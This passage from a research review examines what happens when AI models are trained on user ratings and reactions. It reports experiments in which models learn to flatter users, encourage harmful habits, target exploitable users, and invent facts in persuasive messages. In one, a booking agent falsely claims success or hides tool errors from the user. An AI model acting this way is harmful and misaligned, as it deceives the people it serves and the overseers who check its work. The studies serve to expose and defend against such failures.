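Other signs did suggest a slowdown. The developers rejected more than half of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to the rest. Becker and colleagues list this low reliability among the likely causes of the slowdown. A company might have recognised the problem if it knew what acceptance rate to expect from a tool that saves time, but it would need a trial like this one to find that rate.

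The developers' continued use of Cursor may not have been a mistake either. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have been willing to trade speed for ease, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear. Continued use was a misleading measure of finished work per hour, but it may have been a fair measure of success if success includes how tiring the work is.

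The 19% applies to a narrow setting, with developers who knew the code very well and old, complicated projects that averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues expect AI to help more with small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools have also improved. A second trial (METR, 2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

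METR doesn't trust these estimates and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say exactly how long a task had taken.

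A strong preference for a tool can make it harder to test whether the preference is justified. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that they value it, but the first trial had shown that they could value a tool that slowed them down. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would also drive away more of those who rely on AI most.

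### Advice that people like

People who ask for personal advice often can't test the answer as a programmer can by running code, and they may prefer an answer that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too readily. They first gave 11 language models requests for advice. On general questions, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

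Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people read a description of a quarrel in which the forum had blamed the narrator. Each then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people each discussed a conflict in their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a model. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

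| Effect of the sycophantic version | Written quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic version also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who compared the two versions by ratings or by users' intention to return would choose the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to apologise. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flattering.

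Cheng and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the change in the model must have caused both the better ratings and the reduced willingness to make amends. The effect held for different kinds of people, and whether the model's style was warm or machine-like. One possible reason is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often.

The experiments are less conclusive about harm. Being less willing to apologise is a bad result in the written quarrels, where many readers had agreed that the narrator was wrong. But nobody had judged who was at fault in the live chats, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also asked about intentions immediately afterwards and did not observe whether anyone apologised or returned to the chatbot. Their result therefore concerns a predictor of returns, not the returns that companies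 log.

A real product's records can show whether users approve of harmful conversations outside an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy. In others, it wrote messages that the user appeared to send to a partner word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

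Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true across subjects, so differences in ratings between subjects, such as relationship advice and programming help, don't fully explain the result.

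The result agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but it is a correlation. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, and users who seek this kind of conversation may also rate more generously. Users gave a thumbs up or down to whole conversations rather than to the risky responses, and the data include only users who chose to rate. A language model classified the conversations, sometimes wrongly. The logs show that risky conversations receive good ratings in a widely used product, but the experiments provide better evidence that flattery can cause good ratings.

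The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't theirs, but above average where they seemed to have come to believe something false. This is probably because the researchers often recognised the first two harms by expressions of regret, such as a user writing that a message to a partner "wasn't me". Users who had accepted a false belief usually didn't know that anything was wrong, and some thanked Claude for it.

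A thumbs-down can therefore track harm once the user has discovered it. Users can discover that a message was bad only after sending it and seeing the reply, and many will never return to the conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed regret that a user expressed in a new chat or only to friends. Asking for ratings a week later might catch more of these cases, but it wouldn't help with false beliefs the user still holds.

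Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor risky answers, as users' ratings did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the responses that the reward model scored highest. Anthropic had trained the reward model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for its score did not change the share of risky responses much. So the reward model neither strongly reproduced the bias in users' ratings nor corrected for it. The test has limited precision, because the language model that classified the responses sometimes gave different labels to apparently equivalent answers.

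## Training on recorded user reactions

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of signal matters in training by varying the signal while keeping the chatbot, the logs and the method the same. Their paper, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation that Meta had opened to the public.

### One chatbot, several signals

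The BlenderBot logs cover August 2022 to January 2023 and contain 3.1 million messages each from the chatbot and its users. Pang and colleagues labelled each chatbot message as good or bad according to what the user did next. Under one rule, a message was good if the user replied at all. Others set a minimum reply length of 5 or 20 words. The last three required a reply of at least 5 words with a certain tone, as judged by existing classifiers. One required a positive tone, another a positive or neutral tone, and the third a joyful tone.

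For each rule, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the chatbot's message. BlenderBot then drafted 20 replies to a conversation, and they kept the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared it with an ordinary BlenderBot reply to the same conversation and were told to look for sensible, engaging and friendly replies. GPT-3.5 checked the replies for unwanted behaviour. As a control, the researchers also tested the draft to which BlenderBot gave the highest probability, a selection method that uses no user signal.

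The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage that the ordinary reply won.

| Reply selected for | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary reply) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Its own probability | +3 | 16% | 7% | 43% |
| Any answer from the user | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
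| An answer of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| An answer of 5 words or more | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| A positive or neutral answer | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| A positive answer | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| A joyful answer | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Selecting messages for their predicted chance of getting any reply made the chatbot more controversial, and crowdworkers liked it no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked users into replying once more. This tactic could have come from the logs, because the classifier would have learned to score provocative messages highly if users there tended to answer them.

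Selecting for long user replies gave the largest lead, but unfriendly chatbot messages also became more common. A long reply can be a tirade against the chatbot, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. Selecting for joyful replies gave nearly as large a lead and halved the share of controversial chatbot messages. But a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

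The chatbot also asked for information more often in the control, where the selection used only its own probabilities, so the user signals explain only part of that increase. In direct comparisons with the control, the version for long answers won by 37% to 29.5% and the one for joyful answers by 33% to 29%. These leads are smaller than those over the ordinary replies.

### What the comparison isolates

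Every version chose from drafts by the same model, using classifiers of the same design, so differences between the signals' effects come from the labelling rule or from chance. A company that releases a newly trained chatbot usually changes several things at once and can't separate their effects this way.

The side effects appeared even though the selection was mild. Choosing the best of 20 drafts gives a KL divergence of only about 2 from the ordinary chatbot. Reinforcement learning could change the chatbot more, because it can make a kind of reply common even if it hardly ever appears among 20 drafts. Pang and colleagues did not try it, and they warn that it might need safeguards against gaming their imperfect classifiers. On test data with equal numbers of good and bad messages, the classifiers were right 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

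They dropped two other signals, how many more messages and how many more words the user would send, because the classifiers were even worse at predicting them. The predictions were right less than 60% of the time, as the problem of credit assignment would suggest.

The figures for behaviour are uncertain, because each comes from only 200 replies and Pang and colleagues tested only the preferences for statistical significance. A rough calculation, treating the replies as independent, suggests that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the drop from 17% to 8.5% about once in 100 times, the rise from 17% to 24.5% about once in 16, and the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% about once in four. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, since all three rules about tone reduced both behaviours, while selecting for any answer or for longer answers never reduced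 either.

The evidence that people didn't prefer the version selected for getting any answer from the user is also weak. It comes from 100 comparisons, too few to rule out a true lead or deficit of about 15 points. Pang and colleagues collected another 100 comparisons only for signals that did well in the first 100, so luck may have slightly inflated those signals' leads.

GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time, which is good agreement, but even a few errors matter for a behaviour that occurs in only 9% of replies. BlenderBot was small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters, and its replies averaged about 20 words. A better model would produce different drafts to choose from. Nobody showed the selected replies to BlenderBot's users, so we don't know from this study whether they would bring longer or happier answers.

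### When predicted acceptance chooses the code

A coding assistant could choose its suggestions in the same way, by predicting which one the programmer will accept. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied this with GitHub's Copilot. They start from the programmer's time. A suggestion takes time to appear and to check, and it saves time only if the programmer accepts it and needs less time to edit it than to write the code. Under their assumptions, showing it is worthwhile only if the probability of acceptance exceeds

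(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance).

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, writing 30 and editing 10, with no wait. The threshold is then 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. These invented times give the same threshold as Cursor's illustrative reward for Tab, but the formula's threshold varies with the situation. Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict how long a programmer would take to check a suggestion, so they used only the probability of acceptance.

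Mozannar and colleagues had logs from 535 Microsoft programmers, who had seen nearly 169,000 suggestions. In the test data, programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. A filter could hide 52.9% of them, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those it would hide. Out of 1,000 suggestions, it would hide 529, including 46 that programmers would have accepted, and leave 471, of which they would accept 179. The acceptance rate would rise to 38%, although the suggestions themselves would be no better and programmers would lose a fifth of those they wanted. (The researchers calculate 45.6%, which they expect is too high.) The filter may still be useful, because it would spare programmers 483 suggestions they would have rejected. But the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that it saves time, and the researchers call for a user study to find out.

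Predicted acceptance is more misleading when it decides which suggestion to show. Suppose a function has seven lines and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The first line alone is right 90% of the time, but the whole function is right only 48% of the time. A programmer who accepts only correct code will accept the single line more often, even though the whole function would save much more work.

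To test this, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from the existing code and the suggestion. They then used it to score candidate suggestions for 164 Python problems. The candidates for each problem were its correct solution cut off at every possible point, so the ideal choice was always the complete solution. When the prompt contained only a description of the function, the top-scoring candidate was about equally likely to be any length. When the prompt also included the first one to three lines of code, the top-scoring candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which could be just the word "return".

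The experiment supports Fu's warning at GitHub that a focus on acceptance favours short suggestions, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a product. The prediction model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected for display, which may already have been short. Mozannar and colleagues also didn't train a code model on the predictions. A reward that accounts for a suggestion's size, as Cursor's does, might prevent the problem.

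Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In an earlier study, 21 programmers watched their own sessions and labelled their activities, such as thinking about the code or looking at documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. The programmers labelled their sessions afterwards, when they knew what they had accepted, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, a reward model given only the code will count some rejections against the suggestion when the programmer was just busy with something else.

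### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Liu and colleagues labeled chat conversations by hand and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback on the previous response, most of it negative. They used GPT-4o-mini to find such feedback in two large collections of conversations and compared several ways to train on it.

The simplest way to train on recorded reactions uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The alternative is to have a better model write a new answer and train on that. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write answers from either the original request alone or the request and the user's complaint. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer, more complicated requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both. The table shows the scores of two small models after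 training on the WildChat collection.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Positive and negative labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

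Training on the labels alone helped Vicuna little, and it helped Mistral much less than training on a better model's answers to random requests. Using the content of the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores but lowered both models' WildBench scores compared with new answers written without it. With the other collection, using the content again lowered both WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

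Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. WildBench requests usually state clearly what the user wants, whereas a complaint often reveals a wish that the original request didn't mention. A model that learns to satisfy unstated wishes may follow a clear request less closely. A separate comparison of GPT-4o-mini's answers fits this explanation. A reward model preferred the answer written using the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but 19% of the time when it was given only the original request.

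*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* disputes the conclusion that such feedback is a poor signal and attributes that conclusion to the evaluation method. Its experiments damage good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes all users instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revises the damaged answer with different amounts of feedback.

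| Feedback | Fixed by Qwen3-8B | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 86% |
| The answer is wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What the problem is | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

The smaller model improved about three times as much when users explained the fix as when they only said something was wrong. This is the clearest evidence that the content of a user's message is more useful than the fact that the user complained.

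The paper then examined feedback from real conversations, in cases where only the revision that used the feedback had solved the problem. A judge model picked that revision 34% of the time when Gemini had written both versions and 54% of the time when Qwen had, with ties counted as failures. The reward model of Liu and colleagues may have undervalued feedback in the same way. However, a general bias against feedback can't fully explain their benchmark results, because the same grader recorded gains on one benchmark and losses on the other.

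The results from real conversations are also weaker than those from the damaged answers. A model decided whether a revision had solved the problem by checking whether it addressed the user's feedback, which favours revisions written with access to that feedback. The model's decisions agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 on the damaged answers. The paper's experiments also didn't include training a model on the feedback.

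The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Before its experiments on real conversations, the later paper discarded just over half of the feedback because it wouldn't apply to other users with the same request. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training on that correction could teach a model to give vegan recipes to everyone. Liu and colleagues did not remove such cases, which may be why their models did worse on clearly worded requests.

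### Learning from the next message itself

Newer methods use the user's message to work out which words in the response to change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) does this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from how it behaves when given extra information. The method needs no reward model or labels.

Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been YES or NO only. The training program puts this complaint into the original prompt as a future message and calculates how probable each word of the old answer would have been. The learning signal for each token (a word or part of a word) is

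log [probability with the user's next message / probability without it].

If "water" had a probability of 0.5 without the complaint and 0.05 with it, its signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. "YES" becomes more probable with the complaint, so training reinforces it. A single reward of −1 for the whole answer would penalise the correct word along with the unnecessary ones.

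Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 conversations from WildChat in which users expressed dissatisfaction, asked for corrections or gave similar signals. Excluding about 6,000 that had no second user message left 14,000. Training improved Qwen3-8B on all five of their main tests. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, its win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding questions.

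These gains didn't come from imitating the answers in the logs, which older GPT models had written. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%. The method worked better on conversations that had already been selected for useful feedback. With a random WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B improved by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6 and became slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

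OpenClaw-RL's judge takes a score from a user's message and, where there is a correction, a hint. Wang and colleagues compared training on scores, on hints, and on both. With simulated users, an agent that learned from both needed about 10 sessions to pick up the users' preferences, compared with 14 for scores alone and 30 for hints alone. Hints were more informative than scores but less frequent.

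The choice of hint also mattered. The judge writes several hints, and the system keeps the one under which the model's most likely next words overlap most with those it would choose without a hint. This avoids large, unstable changes. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, learning took 12.5 sessions with this selection and about 16 with a randomly chosen hint, no better than with scores alone. The simulated users wanted things easy to see and describe, such as no bold text, longer comments on homework or phrases like "well done!", so the experiment doesn't show that the method would teach an agent to get its facts right.

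### Which misreadings remain

Pang and colleagues' rule for long answers accepts both a twenty-word insult and twenty words of thanks, but training that uses the content of the message treats them differently. It also no longer treats a change of subject as a judgment of the previous response. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4. The second message hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so training would barely change the model. They show this for a small set of examples, not for the logs as a whole.

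The same property could help with re-runs. If a manager replies only "do it again" to a good sales report, Wang and colleagues' judge would probably score this as −1. Self-distillation should give a much smaller penalty, because the reply contains little that would make any sentence in the report less probable. None of these studies tested recurring tasks, however. If the manager instead writes "do it again, but include the northern region", the model still has to tell whether the first report was incomplete or she wants something new this week.

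Other misreadings persist because the user's words are themselves misleading. A user who praises a chatbot for getting around its safety rules gives feedback that is clear and relevant but harmful to train on. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious instructions and false corrections could corrupt a model that trains on them directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish harmless signals from hostile ones. They suggest, but don't test, adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message. The added principles would also have to handle sincere mistakes, such as a manager insisting that a correct total is wrong.

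Users also can't report errors they haven't noticed, however carefully the model reads their messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward that users implicitly assign to responses. If users value flattery, as the participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, maximising that reward will teach the model to flatter them.

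Finally, these methods learn nothing from users who don't write again. The 6,000 single-exchange conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues left out could include people who got what they needed and people who gave up. Pang and colleagues' simplest rule counts both groups as dissatisfied. Excluding these conversations avoids that mistake, but the model then learns only from people who continue the conversation.

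## Training on simulated users

Researchers can learn little about gaming from old logs, so to study it they need users who respond to each new version of a chatbot. Such an experiment could harm real people, so several teams have had language models play the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used this method in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to test whether a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would learn to manipulate the people who give them.

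### From simulated ratings to a trained policy

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for it to respond to. A second language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. In three of the four settings, this second model was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini played the user because Llama's behaviour wasn't realistic enough.

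The simulated users were poor at following instructions to give thumbs only occasionally, so the researchers derived the thumbs from the ratings. They counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and left the rest out of training. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made the liked responses more probable and the disliked ones less probable. KTO suits user reactions because it doesn't need two rated answers to the same request. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers evaluated the version with the highest ratings because a developer would probably release that one.

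| Setting | What earns a high rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user struggles with a habit such as gambling or smoking | Approval of the habit | Almost no harmful advice | Encourages the habit and leaves out its consequences |
| Booking: the user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Almost no deception | Hides the failure, often by claiming success |
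| Advice on an action: the user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | The user takes the step and enjoys it | Some harmful advice | Users take the step much more often |
| Political questions: the user's question reveals an opinion | Strong agreement | Frequent agreement | More agreement, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Because GPT-4o-mini judged most of the behaviour, the size of the changes is less certain than their direction.

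### An agent that hides a failed booking

In the booking setting, the agent asks for the details, calls the booking tool and receives an error. The user sees only what the agent writes. If the agent reports the error, the user tends to give it a low rating even though the agent did nothing wrong, so the rating doesn't measure the quality of the response. The agent learned to game the rating by claiming that the booking had succeeded, trying to talk the user out of booking, or asking for more information as if it hadn't called the tool yet.

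In one example, a user wants a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The tool returns a message that the reservation system is unavailable, with an instruction not to give false information. The trained agent tells the user that it has booked the table. The user would find out at the restaurant that there was no booking, long after the good rating had entered the training data.

The booking tool in this setting always fails, so the agent can never earn a good rating by making the booking. In a real product, most bookings would succeed, and honest replies would usually earn good ratings. The agent would still have an incentive to lie about failed bookings, because it sees the error message and can behave differently when there is one. Developers could counter this by checking what the agent says against the tool output in their logs and penalising false claims.

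The deception also carried over between settings. A model trained only to give advice on risky actions consistently lied when tested on bookings. When the booking agent had to write out its reasoning before replying, it stopped inventing booking details but still didn't mention the error.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

In these first experiments, a harmful response could raise any user's rating. This is plausible for bookings, because no user can see the tool. It is less plausible for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice more highly than approval of a habit they want to break. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into an exploitable group, who rewarded approval of their habits, and a group who did not. The chatbot received notes about each user, as if from earlier conversations. These notes described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent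 on the chatbot and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers changed only a user's character traits in the notes, a model trained on 10% exploitable users switched from safe to harmful advice.

Training uses the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples, which may help explain how so few users can have this effect. That sixteenth is 6.25% of all conversations, so if the 2% with exploitable users received the top ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. The chatbot also earns the most reward by treating the groups differently and telling each one what that group rewards.

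A developer could easily miss this. In a random sample of 100 conversations, only two on average would involve an exploitable user, and there is a 13% chance that none would. Williams and colleagues also ran two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, but the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model. These benchmarks don't contain the notes that trigger the harmful behaviour.

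The notes didn't have to mention gullibility. In further experiments, half the users were exploitable, and the researchers varied what set them apart:

- When exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the red group. It did so slightly faster than when the notes called users gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more careful.
- When both groups began with identical messages and notes, the model could identify exploitable users only from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others.

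The second result matters for users who are not exploitable. If the model can't reliably distinguish them from exploitable users, it will harm some of them too, even though their own ratings would have discouraged the harmful behavior.

Reading the model's reasoning is also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked for it, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

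### Two safeguards and how they backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety examples to every round of training, using two public datasets in which people had compared helpful and harmless responses with worse ones. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy talk. They did improve the model's results on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

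The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations before training if it classified the chatbot's behaviour as harmful. The researchers tried three versions of the filter, based on a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm on which anything above 2 was removed. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

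The filter stopped the booking agent's false claims of success, but the agent learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by questioning whether they should take the trip. This is harder to detect, because raising doubts about the weather at the destination can be honest advice. The researchers had shown the judge the tool's error messages and told it that users couldn't see them, but it still let many of these conversations through.

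The judge worked well on therapy conversations, and those it accepted were much less harmful than the model's usual output. The model still learned to encourage harmful habits from them. The highest-rated accepted conversations were probably those in which the chatbot expressed as much approval as the judge allowed, and the model then went further. A filter therefore has to remove mild versions of a behaviour as well as obvious ones, which means discarding some acceptable responses too.

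### Asking for the rating after the consequences

Filtering relies on the conversation, but much of the harm happens afterwards. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the method in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), instead delays the rating until the simulated user has acted on the chatbot's advice and seen a simulated result.

The experiments used chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, and the user has to ask about the features. Llama-3.1-70B played the user, chose whether to buy and compared pairs of conversations, and the chatbot learned from these preferences. Llama also served as the world model, which predicts what happens after the user acts.

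True utility separately measures how well the purchase turned out. It is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks a required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a user needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when a suitable one costs $800, the utility is 0.8.

An immediate rating depends on what the user expects, and the chatbot can change that. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the user buys nothing and the utility is 0. If it lies so persuasively that the user is 95% sure of getting an 8K set at the best price, the user expects

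0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie. With hindsight, the user rates the chatbot after learning that the set isn't 8K, so the honest answer scores 0 and the lie scores −1.

In simulation, training a Llama-2-7B chatbot on immediate feedback raised its satisfaction ratings but pushed true utility below zero. Training it on hindsight feedback raised both. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama-3-8B shopping chatbot with 200 people, half of whom used each version.

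| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two versions received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer comparing them by those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. People's ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases turned out.

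The participants were real people doing an artificial task. The researchers told them which feature they needed, gave them prewritten chatbot answers and didn't ask them to spend their own money. Someone who had researched televisions beforehand might have caught the lie.

### What hindsight assumes about the simulator

Liang and colleagues mainly assume that the world model's predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. They can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the chatbot can't improve a predicted result by describing a product more favourably. They don't require the world model to be accurate.

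This removes one reason to deceive, but how often the world model errs still matters. Suppose it mistakes 20% of ordinary televisions for 8K ones. The lie then earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than honesty. But if it makes this mistake for 60% of one brand's televisions, lying about that brand earns 0.2 on average, which is better than honesty. The chatbot then learns to steer users toward that brand, even though it had no influence on the errors.

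The shopping experiments barely test whether the simulator can predict consequences, because the product table already shows whether a television has 8K resolution. For a sales report, the simulator would have to predict whether the manager will notice that a region is missing and how the omission will harm her. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated chains of consequences will need more adaptable simulation.

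The method may also miss harm to people who don't act. In the study with participants, those who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. With hindsight, the booking agent's simulated user would discover a false claim of success, because they would arrive to find no reservation. But a user whom the agent had talked out of the trip would learn nothing new unless the simulator showed what would have happened with honest advice, such as a successful booking an hour later.

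### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had simulated people choose between competing messages rather than rate them. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with two messages for each source text. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different life stories, who explained their reactions and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reactions.

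El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but the simulated audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the source text. In a pitch for a watch case, a model added a "silicone" material that the product description didn't mention, and in a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

The table shows results for the method that includes the reactions. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged how many messages were harmful.

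| Task and harm | Qwen: gain (points) | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: gain (points) | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
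| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou's results are more mixed than their conclusion that competition consistently makes models less aligned. Each test used 1,024 source texts, so Llama's rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches. A rough calculation that treats messages as independent suggests that chance could explain every increase in the table except Qwen's disinformation on social media. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Across both training methods, 18 of 20 comparisons showed an increase, which is better evidence of a general tendency, although many of those comparisons share the same messages.

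The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. Both rises in deceptive marketing are relative to a very low starting rate.

Populism is also a debatable measure of harm. El and Zou count it because it simplifies issues and sets groups against each other, but a populist statement can accurately represent a populist candidate. Disinformation and misrepresentation are clearer failures because the message contradicts its source or adds to it.

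### How realistic are the simulated users?

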